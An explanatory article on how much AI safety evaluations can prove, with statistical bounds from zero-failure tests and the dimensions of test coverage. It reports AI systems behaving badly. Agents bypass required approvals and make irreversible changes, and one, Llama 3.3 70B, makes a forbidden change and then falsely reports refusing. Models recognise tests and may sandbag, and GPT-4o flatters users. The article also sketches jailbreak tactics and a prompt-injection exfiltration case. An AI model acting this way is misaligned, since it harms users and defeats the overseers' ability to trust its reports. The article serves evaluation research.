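# How much a safety evaluation of an AI system must cover and disclose

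## What a safety evaluation is asked to establish

A safety evaluation is a planned test or study of whether an AI system can cause, or tends to cause, a stated kind of harm. Evaluators usually give the system a series of questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. The questions may be a fixed list with a marking scheme. To stage a situation, evaluators may build a mock office or computer network, give the system tools and a task, and record each step it takes. Developers run much of this testing, before and after they release a model, and outside organisations run some of it.

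Developers need to test a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) because they don't program its abilities line by line. The abilities emerge as the model is trained on a great deal of data. Developers discover them through testing, and sometimes miss them even then, as Barnett and Thiergart noted in *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley.

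### Capabilities, tendencies and safeguards

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do when someone makes a real effort to draw out its abilities. An evaluator might put a model on a practice network with a known security hole and tell it to break in. If the model succeeds at the task, its developer has a safety problem. Otherwise the result is clean, meaning that the evaluators saw no safety failure of the kind they were looking for.

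An evaluation's results depend heavily on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out what a system can do through prompting, tools, further training or repeated attempts. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) separates competence (having a capability) from performance (showing it successfully). Evaluators observe only performance. A model that fails to break into the practice network may lack the skill, or it may have had a poor prompt, too few attempts or no debugging tool.

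An evaluation of tendencies (called propensities in the technical literature) tests what a system does when it could act in several ways. For example, if a coding assistant cannot finish a job because a file is missing, the evaluation can test whether it tells the user or invents the contents and reports success. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes roughly similar tests, including some for whether models conceal obstacles from users, take destructive actions or exceed their permissions.

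A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capability from causing harm, such as refusal training, a filter or an access limit. Testers evaluate a safeguard by attacking it to see whether an adversary can "break through", a phrase from *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). For example, they might spend a week trying to talk a chatbot into giving poison-making instructions that its filter should block, by rewording the request, playing a role or approaching the subject in small steps over a long conversation.

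The labels for types of evaluation are not standard. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) counts attempts to break a model's guardrails as capability evaluation. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) lists assessments of a company's safety protocols as a separate type. In *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses "safety eval" more narrowly, only for tests of a model's tendencies and of whether it did the right thing given a particular input. Judging from two companies' documents which one has tested more therefore requires checking how each uses the terms.

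A good result of one kind does not substitute for a good result of another. A model may never offer unprompted to help a poisoner and still be capable of giving that help, in which case the claim that the public can use it safely depends entirely on refusal training and filters. If the model lacks the necessary knowledge, gaps in the filters matter much less.

### Who relies on the results

Developers use safety evaluations to make decisions about their own models. Anthropic uses the results of its evaluations to decide whether a model is ready to deploy, which safeguards to ship with it and what the next round of safety training should work on. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described to NPR a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before the release decision.

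Regulators can attach consequences to the same results. Barnett and Thiergart, for instance, want development to stop when evaluations reveal an unacceptable danger. Testing by independent third parties can also help customers decide what to buy and can support public trust, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. The public learns about evaluations mostly through the model report, also called a system card, in which a developer describes a model's risks, tests and safeguards.

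These readers have access to different information. The developer's staff can open the logs, while a hospital's purchasing office has only a PDF, and NPR found that such documents can give little detail about how the developer reached its results. The wording of a claim can also mislead. Anthropic explains that when it calls a model safer than the previous one, it means the model scored better on a set of tests.

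### Finding a failure and excluding one

Suppose testers send a chatbot a thousand requests for a poison recipe and it answers one of them correctly. If the testers have checked that the test itself was not at fault, this proves that the chatbot can give out the recipe. Passing any number of tests, however, doesn't rule out other failures. A chatbot that refuses all thousand requests might still provide the recipe if a request is reworded, translated into Portuguese, or repeated after the developer has connected the chatbot to a search engine.

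When a system passes its tests, it is less likely to fail often under the conditions tested, and with some assumptions one can estimate how much less likely. But the estimated chance of failure never reaches zero, and the estimate does not extend to untested conditions. Testing every condition is impossible because, as OpenAI acknowledges, nobody can put a model in every environment it might encounter.

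Casper and colleagues conclude that the worst behaviour testers find is typically only a lower bound on the worst a model could do, so evaluations tend to underestimate worst-case risk. In one of their examples, from April 2025, OpenAI's evaluations reportedly missed GPT-4o's excessive tendency to flatter and agree with users (sycophancy), which led it to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some of them, including self-harm. For safeguards, they cite a competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 exploits against the guardrails of 19 AI systems already in production.

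In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart describe how evaluators test an existing model for dangerous capabilities. Evaluators list the ways the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that stand in for the harmful acts, and try to get the model to perform those tasks. If it can, some action follows, such as withholding the model. If it cannot, evaluators usually infer that the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy.

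For that inference to hold, the list of harms must be complete. The proxy task must be a necessary step, so that a model that fails it could not do the real task another way. The elicitation must also have been good enough to bring out what the model can do.

Their companion paper, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), argues that evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. When a model fails a task, evaluators have no principled method for telling whether they have elicited the capability as fully as anyone could. The model may still succeed with further training, a new way of prompting, or better scaffolding (the software that gives a model tools and organises its attempts).

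On CyberSecEval 2, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of memory error. Researchers on a project called Naptime then gave the same model different scaffolding, and it exploited 71% of them in a single attempt and all of them when it could try repeatedly. GPT-4 Turbo has long since been superseded, but that hardly matters here because the difference came from the evaluators' methods. The 5% figure greatly understated what the model could do.

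The phrase "no upper bounds" slightly overstates the problem. Barnett and Thiergart treat misuse by humans as the easier case, because evaluators only need to get more out of the model than an attacker can, not find everything it could ever do. Evaluators may also have advantages an attacker lacks, such as a version without safety training or permission to train the model for the dangerous task. Those advantages largely disappear if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or if someone steals them. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart judged it extremely likely that evaluations were still missing important threats or failing to draw out models' full capabilities.

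A system acting on its own, against its developer's intentions, is a harder case. It might use abilities that no human evaluator knew how to draw out, and Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify claiming that an evaluation has drawn out all of them. Their claim that failing to draw out an ability does not prove that the system lacks it is therefore very hard to dispute. Their stronger claim, that such a failure is not even strong evidence that the system lacks the ability, depends more on how hard the evaluators tried and which adversary they had in mind. Casper and colleagues report that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all warned that their tests could not rule out certain harmful capabilities.

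### When the model recognises the test

Tests of tendencies have the same asymmetry, and they have a further problem because a model can behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. It affects most safety testing, since practically all useful safety assessments look at behaviour. According to *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026), they do so because researchers do not yet understand the insides of models well enough to judge safety from them.

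Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that one of Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models often expressed awareness of being tested. Apollo therefore concluded that its evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's actual alignment, meaning whether the model behaves as its developers intend. Awareness of testing can undermine capability tests too. Anthropic has warned that a model could "sandbag", or deliberately perform worse during an assessment, as Kumari reported in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (2026).

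A model that suspects it is being tested can behave worse than it would in real use, though one might expect the opposite. OpenAI found that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test instead of the task) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the scores remained useful for comparing models even where they gave inaccurate estimates of how often a model would misbehave.

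People who evaluate AI systems professionally acknowledge the limits of their work. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI systems, told NPR in September 2026 that it is "very difficult" to make results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford who works on AI evaluation, said that researchers have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that moving from single models to groups of interacting agents adds sources of variation. "It's a mess," she said. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models in contexts where they believe nobody is watching them.

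The evaluators still see some value in the work. Conrad Stosz, who heads governance at the research nonprofit Transluce, said it is hard to tell at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, but he ranks their results among the industry's best evidence on safety. Mallen thinks there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some very long-term goal. No test can prove a negative conclusion like this, but the clean results so far make it a reasonable judgement about current systems, though not a guarantee.

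### Coverage, sufficiency and disclosure

In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, the CSET biochemist Steph Batalis (2026) suggests that readers of any result ask what the evaluators actually measured and what claims that supports. In an example from biology, evidence that a model can spot errors inserted into published laboratory protocols is not direct evidence that it can help a user rescue a failed experiment. The test itself may be good, but problems arise when someone infers the second ability from the first.

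Her questions correspond to coverage and sufficiency. Coverage is what the evaluators examined (the harms, system versions, conditions of use and inputs) compared with what could matter. Sufficiency is whether the evidence is enough to support the particular claim someone bases on it, which depends partly on how confident the person relying on that claim needs to be. Disclosure is a separate matter and refers to what the developer or evaluator tells everyone else. Discussions of whether a company has "tested enough" often confuse the three, and an invented case shows why they are distinct.

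A safety evaluation can have broad coverage and complete disclosure and still not support the claim based on it. Suppose a company sells a chatbot for questions about over-the-counter medicines. Its evaluators test every medicine on the list, for adults and for children, in each language the product supports, on the exact version that will go on sale. They publish the whole method, including the marking rule, which counts a reply as safe if it advises the user to ask a pharmacist. The company then claims that the chatbot does not give dangerous doses. The evaluation does not show this, because a reply can advise the user to ask a pharmacist and also give a dangerous dose.

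Suppose instead that the evaluators carefully check the doses themselves, but only for adults asking in English. The company reports exactly what they checked and claims nothing more, so its evidence is sufficient for its claim. But parents will ask about doses for their children, which the evaluators did not check. A company can nearly always make its evidence sufficient by narrowing its claim, which is honest but does not help these parents. The gap is material, in the auditor's sense, if it could change the decision of someone relying on the report, and that depends on who will use the product.

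Suppose instead that the company does all the testing properly and has ample evidence for the broad claim, but publishes only one line stating that the chatbot passed its dosing tests. A pharmacy chain deciding whether to put the chatbot on its website cannot tell this company from one that marked replies by the pharmacist rule or never asked about children. To address this, Barnett and Thiergart proposed requiring developers to publish the assumptions behind their evaluations and justify them to outside experts. If developers could not do so, under the proposal, nobody should draw conclusions about the model beyond the specific tests.

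## What a test without failures proves

Testers can learn something even from a chatbot that refuses a thousand requests for a poison recipe, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose that the chatbot gives out the recipe with the same probability, p, every time someone asks, and that each result is independent of the others. The chance that it refuses one request is then 1 − p, and the chance that it refuses n in a row is (1 − p)^n. A chatbot that fails once in ten requests on average would almost never refuse a thousand in a row, while one that fails once in a million nearly always would. A thousand refusals therefore rule out a high failure rate but not a low one.

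By convention, statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. They reject any failure rate so high that a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. The highest rate that survives is the solution of (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and when p is small the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. So n × p is about 3, and p is about 3/n, a shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three. For a thousand refusals, p is about 0.3%.

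Doctors used the rule of three long before AI evaluators did. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember it whenever someone reports a complication rate of zero, and said it applies to samples of more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 50 operations without a death cannot rule out a death rate of nearly 6%.

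Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the exact formula to AI test sets. AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a system has no failures on 520 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. With no failures in 2,100 prompts, the bound is 0.14%, or one in 701. Both figures hold only for requests like the ones in the test.

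The bound is the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a test without failures, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. "95% confidence" means that testers who use this method repeatedly will set the bound too low at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that a particular system has a 95% chance of having a true rate below the bound. To get that probability, testers would have to start with a prior belief about how often such systems fail and update it with the test result.

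*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people who adopt the 95% upper bound on the failure rate out of caution can go wrong when they use it in later calculations. Suppose a company's test finds no failures and gives an upper bound of 0.57%. If the company expects a million harmful requests a year, that bound corresponds to 5,700 failures. If it treats this upper limit as a forecast, it may spend its safety budget on the wrong problem.

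The formula also applies only if the n trials actually took place. *Silent Success* (2026) describes an automatic release check that passed a system on tests it had never run. A program that counts violations will find zero in an empty folder, and a rule that accepts zero violations will then accept the system. *Silent Success* proposes a third verdict, "unable to determine", which blocks the release just as a failure would. The check should also print the number of cases examined beside the verdict, because readers need that number to calculate a bound.

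### How often a faulty system passes

The same formula gives the rate of false clearance, meaning a clean result for a system that fails too often to be accepted. Suppose a regulator will accept a chatbot only if it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and the chatbot being tested fails on exactly 1 in 1,000. The chance that it gets through 520 prompts without a failure is 0.999^520, or 59.4%, so the test would catch it less than half the time.

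Kaur calculated the chance of a clean result for a range of failure rates and test sizes:

| True failure rate | 250 trials | 520 trials | 2,100 trials | 5,000 trials | 10,000 trials | 100,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 60.7% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
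| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 95.1% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

If a system fails at a rate of one in 1,000, testers need 2,995 trials to bring the chance of seeing no failures and falsely clearing it below 5%, because log(0.05) divided by log(0.999) is 2,994.2. They need 4,603 trials to bring that chance below 1%. Each tenfold cut in the failure rate multiplies the number of trials by about ten, so the 5% threshold requires 299 trials at a rate of one in 100 and 29,956 at one in 10,000.

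Seven of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed have at least 299 items, but the largest has only 2,100. Kaur concludes that such suites are big enough to test for common harms but far too small to test for rare, catastrophic ones. The arithmetic is sound, but nobody knows exactly where real systems fall in the table. Published estimates of failure rates for the most advanced models are sparse, so Kaur had to assume the rates.

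Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* applies statistical tests to published evaluation data and reaches a similar conclusion. Several widely cited evaluations reported that a model lacked a dangerous capability, but they were too small to support that finding at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims.

The 59.4% figure is the chance that a faulty chatbot passes the test, not the chance that a chatbot that passes is faulty. The second chance also depends on how common the fault is. If ten chatbots in a hundred fail once in 1,000 requests and the other ninety never fail, about six faulty ones and all ninety sound ones will pass the 520-prompt test. The test therefore lowers the share of faulty chatbots only from 10% to roughly 6%, and most of the reassurance comes from the assumption that faults are uncommon.

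Showing that one model is safer than another usually takes more trials than putting a bound on one model's failure rate. Suppose the old model fails on 1% of prompts and the new one on 0.5%. Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts per model for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the chance is 22.6%. A developer can therefore have enough evidence to say that a model fails less than 1% of the time, but not enough to say that it is safer than its predecessor.

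### Related prompts and repeated answers

To produce 520 prompts, test writers usually write a few dozen templates and vary the wording. A chatbot that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse the next, so later versions add less information than the first.

Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size, here the number of prompts, by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to get an effective sample size. In this formula, m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ (rho) measures how alike the results within a family are. At ρ = 0 they are no more alike than results from different families, and at ρ = 1 every prompt in a family gives the same result.

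If a test has 520 prompts in 52 families of ten, and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The 520 prompts are then equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.1% instead of 0.57%. With families of 25 and the same ρ, the design effect is 3.4, the effective sample is 153 and the bound is about 2%. If ρ were 1, a test with 52 families would amount to only 52 independent trials, however many prompts each family contained.

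Kaur points out that the effective sample size is only an approximation. A more careful method models the correlation directly with a beta-binomial distribution, and for the 52 families it gives a bound of about 0.8%. Correlation therefore raises the bound, but by less than the effective sample size suggests. Testers can calculate the increase only if they have estimated ρ, and Kaur found that almost no published evaluation reports ρ.

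When a test samples several responses to each prompt, reporting only the number of failed prompts can also hide the rate of bad responses. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an Anthropic model from 2023. Anthropic tried 328 harmful prompts and reported four on which the model gave a response worse than a standard refusal. Four prompts out of 328 gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not give the number of bad responses. There could have been anywhere from four to 20, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. This rate matters more to users than the share of failed prompts, because users receive individual responses.

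Trials are harder to count when the testers are experts. An expert who spends a day trying to break a chatbot might send a hundred messages, each based on the last reply. Kaur counts this as one trial, because the messages are neither independent nor alike. If ten experts each make one such attempt and all fail, n is 10, and the exact formula gives a bound of 26%. This is a bound on the chance that another expert of the same kind would succeed in a day, and a day with an expert is a harder test for a chatbot than a single prompt. It would be wrong to multiply ten experts by a hundred messages and claim the bound for a thousand trials.

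### Many harms tested at once

A large test can also be a collection of small ones. The 2,100-item suite in Kaur's review is the Chinese part of a multiple-choice test called SafetyBench, with 300 questions in each of seven categories. If a model answered every question safely, the bound on its failure rate would be 0.14% overall but 1% for any single category, because only 300 questions cover each one.

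Testing many harms also gives a developer more chances to be wrong. Suppose a developer tests 20 harms with 2,995 prompts each and publishes an all-clear for each harm whose test finds no failures. If the model fails on 1 in 1,000 requests for every harm, each test has a 5% chance of producing a false all-clear. Assuming the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false all-clear is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%.

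Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for this. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of harms, which here leaves 0.25% for each and raises the prompts needed per harm from 2,995 to 5,989. The Simes correction ranks the results by strength and applies Bonferroni's threshold only to the strongest. This is less strict but relies on assumptions about how the tests are related.

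Whether a developer needs to correct for running multiple tests depends on what it wants to claim. Suppose it tests for 20 harms, releases the model only if all 20 tests find no failures, and claims only that no harm occurs as often as once in 1,000 requests. If at least one harm does occur that often, the test for that harm has at most a 5% chance of finding no failures in 2,995 prompts. The other 19 tests can only make a false release less likely, so 2,995 prompts per harm are enough without a correction. The developer needs the correction if it runs 20 tests and advertises whichever ones the model passed.

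### Agents that fail on some runs

An AI agent, a system that uses tools to carry out a task, may do a job safely one time and delete the wrong records the next. *No Task Fails Every Time* (Khurdi, 2026) measured how often this happens. The agents worked in a simulated company's customer-service and IT systems, on 20 tasks that pushed them towards making changes they should not make. In the main task, the agent was supposed to stop and wait for a review board to approve a change.

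Every run started with a fresh copy of the company's database. After each run, a program compared the database with the original and looked for irreversible changes outside the agent's task, including changes that bypassed a required approval. Khurdi ran nine models from six families 2,128 times in total, repeating most tasks eight or 16 times per model. On the main task, at least one model in every family did damage. But no model did damage on every run of any task, and the highest rate was 12 runs out of 16.

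The strongest model in the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, did damage on only one of the 20 tasks, in five of 32 runs. An evaluator who ran that task once would have had a 27 in 32 chance, or 84%, of seeing no damage. The chance of seeing no damage in k runs is (27/32)^k, which is still 51% for four runs. The evaluator would need about 18 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the damage at least once.

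That number is uncertain, because five failures in 32 runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 5.3% to 32.8%. Eight runs would be enough at the highest rate, but the lowest would require about 55. Khurdi had also classed the tests of Opus 4.6 as exploratory in advance, so they do not count towards the study's confirmed findings.

A single run missed the problem 80% of the time, averaged over the 13 pairs of model and task that produced damage during development. Khurdi had used these models to calibrate the tasks. On three models held back for confirmation, the figure was 57.5%, but Khurdi reports it as underpowered because it came from only five pairs, fewer than the minimum of eight Khurdi had set before collecting the data. The estimate also depends on the weighting, and falls to 49.4% when pairs with more damage count for more. In one of the five pairs, more than half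 the runs ended in errors, well above the study's own limit, and Khurdi did not repeat them.

Khurdi also designed the tasks to produce damage often, but not always, so the study provides little evidence of how common such faults are in ordinary work. None of the five damaging pairs from the held-out models failed every time, but Khurdi applies the zero-failure formula with n = 5 and finds that up to 45% of such pairs could still do so.

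Khurdi concludes from these results that testing before release cannot certify agents that take actions, and that checks belong just before an agent does something irreversible. The evidence supports this for tests that try each task once. It does not rule out certification by repeated runs, since 32 runs exposed the fault in Opus 4.6, and 2,995 clean runs of a task would bound the damage rate on it just as they would for a chatbot. Checking each action still makes sense, because an agent that does damage once in 2,000 runs could pass that test and still do damage later.

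The study also shows how bad marking can produce a clean result. In 12 of its 16 runs on the main task, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B made the forbidden change and then declared that it had refused. Someone marking the transcripts would have recorded 12 safe refusals. The simulator's own checks also passed 18 of the 20 runs in which the held-out models did damage on this task. Missed failures weaken the bound in proportion. If a marker catches only half of all failures, a clean result supports a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

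### When an attacker can keep trying

A low failure rate per attempt can still leave a high chance of failure over many attempts. If a chatbot gives out a recipe once in 1,000 requests, someone who asks 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting it.

The calculation becomes harder when a dangerous task has several steps. Evaluators sometimes divide such a task into milestones and test whether the agent can reach each one from a prepared starting point. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed results of this kind from Phuong and colleagues (2024). Two early Gemini models had failed all ten runs at each of four milestones, giving 40 clean results per model.

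The reanalysis calculates how many attempts an agent could make before its chance of finishing the whole task might exceed 1%, where an attempt is one try at one milestone. It allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%. If all four milestones are equally hard, solving (1 − p)^40 = 0.025 for the success rate p gives at most 8.8% at each milestone. The chance of passing all four in a row is then at most 0.088^4, or about six in 100,000.

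The agent's chance of finishing depends on what it loses when it fails. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row, and its chance of finishing stays below 1% for at least 169 attempts. A computer-assisted proof extends this to 185. If it keeps its progress, it needs only four successes in total, and its chance is guaranteed to stay below 1% for only ten attempts. The same 40 clean results are therefore good evidence about an agent that must start again after each failure, but weak evidence about one that keeps its progress.

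Both figures assume the agent is no more likely to succeed from positions it reaches by itself than from those the evaluators prepared. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the test does not check this assumption. The guarantee can also fail if the agent learns from its failures or finds a way to skip a milestone.

### Stopping early and following leads

So far we have assumed that testers fix the number of trials in advance and keep to it. In practice they look at results as they arrive. Suppose a team plans to test a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 requests, using 2,995 prompts. After a failure at prompt 400, the team decides that the prompt was flawed and starts again. If it allows itself three attempts, the chance of at least one run without failures rises from 5% to 14%. If it keeps restarting, it will eventually get such a run from any chatbot that has some chance of passing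 each prompt.

Sequential tests let testers look at the results as they go without losing the guarantee. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi adapt the sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s. After each trial, the testers compare how well the results so far fit an unacceptable failure rate and an acceptable one. They stop when the comparison crosses a threshold they set beforehand. When the dangerous capability is absent, this takes up to 40% fewer trials on average than a fixed-size test with the same guarantees.

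The saving does not lower the minimum number of trials for a clean result. If testers clear a system after n trials without a failure, a system that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 0.999^n chance of being cleared, whatever stopping rule they use. To keep that chance below 5%, they still need 2,995 clean trials. The saving must therefore be relative to larger tests, which allow an occasional failure.

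Testers also choose questions based on earlier answers. When a chatbot hesitates over a question about chemistry, a good tester asks ten more questions about chemistry. This finds faults efficiently, but the results no longer show how often the system fails overall, because the tester focused on areas where failure seemed likely. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) offers a method for this kind of search that stays valid whatever the tester asks next.

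A tester can treat the evaluation as a series of bets, starting with an imaginary dollar. Before each case, the tester bets that the system will fall short of a required score on some group of inputs. The payouts are set so that no strategy makes money on average if the system meets the standard on every sufficiently large group. In that case, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5%, whichever cases the tester picks and whenever the tester stops. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the system falls short on at least one such group.

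Zhou and colleagues tried the method on a language-model system that reads clinical notes and records facts about patients' lives, such as whether they have stable housing. The system agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but only 58% of the time in its worst category. With the required score set at 83%, an automated tester learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were. It also found the fault more often than testing plans fixed in advance. In a separate simulation, a tester that already knew where the fault was could prove it with 15 to 25 cases.

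Passing a system takes longer than failing one. The tester must first set a budget of test cases, and Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid method can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the tester has used the whole budget. A pass means only that the tester's search strategy did not keep finding failures. In the simulation, the less capable testers often passed faulty systems. A pass supports a claim about the whole system only if the tester's strategy would eventually find any fault that exists, and then only as the budget grows very large.

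The experiments also tested for fairly large faults, in groups that made up at least 5% of all inputs. Suppose a chatbot gives out a poison recipe once in 10,000 requests, and every failure falls within a group that makes up 5% of requests. The chatbot would still be safe on 99.8% of the requests in that group. To catch this fault, a tester would need a standard far stricter than 83% and far more than 20 cases.

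## What has to be tested

If a chatbot refuses 2,995 requests for a poison recipe, its testers can bound how often it gives out the recipe in response to similar requests. Running more trials tightens the bound but does not extend it to advice on stalking, the version of the chatbot that the company's own engineers use, a two-hour conversation, or requests in teenage slang. These examples correspond to four dimensions of coverage: the harms considered, the object tested, the test conditions and the inputs.

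### The harms considered

Evaluators usually start from a list of harms, and they are unlikely to look for anything missing from it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose independent audits of the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. They want auditors to examine at least four categories of risk:

- Intentional misuse, in which people use a system to cause harm, for example to commit fraud, attack computer networks or develop weapons.
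- Unintended system behaviour, in which a system does something that neither its developer nor its user wanted, such as permanently deleting critical files. This category includes a system that pursues goals of its own.
- Information security failures, such as the theft of a model's weights or of customers' data.
- Emergent social phenomena, meaning harms that grow out of people's dealings with AI and do not fit neatly under misuse or malfunction. Emotional dependence on a chatbot is an example.

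They also compared these categories with the safety policies of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with two state laws, and with the code of practice under the EU's AI Act. In January 2026 the comparison looked like this:

| Risk category | Company policies | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Partial | Partial | Full |
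| Unintended system behaviour | Partial | Partial | Full |
| Information security | Full | Full | Full |
| Emergent social phenomena | Partial | None | Partial |

A developer could therefore test for everything in the two state laws without checking whether its chatbot makes lonely users dependent on it. But all the companies share one column, so a grade of "partial" may cover large differences between them, and a company may mention a risk in its policy without having tested for it.

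To check their list, Brundage and colleagues went through the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI. Every incident fitted one of the four categories, except those that involved other kinds of AI, such as self-driving cars, and those that did little harm, such as invented citations in a book on machine learning. This is good evidence that the list covers past harms that someone reported, but weaker evidence that it covers new ones. The categories are also so broad that an incident can easily fit one, and a tester cannot work out from "unintended system behaviour" which behaviour to look for.

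Brundage and colleagues also limited the list to risks that they could link directly to what a company does or fails to do. They deliberately excluded slower changes, such as people losing analytical skills because they rely on AI, or a society becoming more vulnerable to power cuts. That limit is sensible for an audit of one company, but it means a clean audit provides no evidence about those changes.

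Barnett and Thiergart treat misuse by humans as the easier case, as they do with elicitation. Experts in the field may find every route to harm that an ordinary criminal would find, though anticipating what a well-funded state would find is much harder. A system acting on its own might notice a route that no human has considered.

### The object tested

A safety test result applies to the version of an AI system that was tested, but people often apply it to other versions too. AI companies save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. They may then adapt one checkpoint for the public, another for a large customer and a third for their own staff. The released product also includes instructions, filters and tools that the developer adds around the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) separates research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different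 protections at each stage.

Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating one part, or a simplified version, as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways to make this error.

Portfolio blindness means testing the most visible or best-behaved system and overlooking the rest. For example, evaluators might correctly find that a company's public chatbot is well controlled while the company's engineers use an internal version that can edit files and run programs without asking. The finding would then be a poor guide to the company's overall risk.

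Configuration drift occurs when the system around a model changes but the model stays the same. A company might test its chatbot with a strict filter, then relax the filter two weeks later because customers complain about needless refusals. Connecting a search engine or sending some users to a cheaper model can also make the old results misleading. Even without any change, the results are misleading if the evaluators tested a trial set-up that never matched the product.

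Components that are safe separately can also be unsafe together. For example, an assistant that reads customer records and another that sends emails may each pass their own tests. Once a company connects them, an attacker can hide an instruction in one customer record that makes the pair email the other records to a stranger. Testing components separately can also overstate the risk, because strong controls around a model with dangerous abilities may keep the risk low.

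A mismatched security boundary arises when evaluators test a well-defended route to a model and ignore a poorly defended one. For example, they might spend a month attacking a public service that has logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse. An intruder who can copy the model's weights from a poorly protected research server can run the model without any of those defences. According to Brundage and colleagues, thieves have already stolen AI research secrets from at least two leading companies.

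They conclude from these errors that auditors should examine the company as a whole, though they admit this is hard. The conclusion is convincing for claims about a company's overall risk. But a pharmacy that wants to know whether one chatbot gives correct doses can find out from tests of that exact product, as configured on the pharmacy's website.

Some safety claims are about models that do not exist yet. Developers test current models for precursor capabilities, weaker abilities that they expect to appear before dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add protections when they find them. For this to work, the precursor must come first, and the gap must be long enough for someone to notice the precursor. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model will probably write simple programs before it can write programs with hidden back doors, but they know of no method for predicting how large such gaps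 are or whether they exist.

### With and without safeguards

The most important test condition is often whether the safeguards are on. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that developers should test with and without them because the results measure different things.

A test with safeguards off estimates the harm an attacker could do after getting past them. An attacker might find a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards), retrain the model through a service the developer sells, or steal the weights. A test with safeguards on shows what people can get out of the current product. This is only a lower bound on the harm, because attackers keep inventing new jailbreaks.

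Each combination of results points to a different decision:

| | Model refuses dangerous requests | Model often complies |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous capability found | Low risk, probably even with published weights | Release may be safe, but the next model needs better safeguards |
| Dangerous capability found | Restricted access may be safe if the safeguards hold and nobody steals the weights | No release until the safeguards improve |

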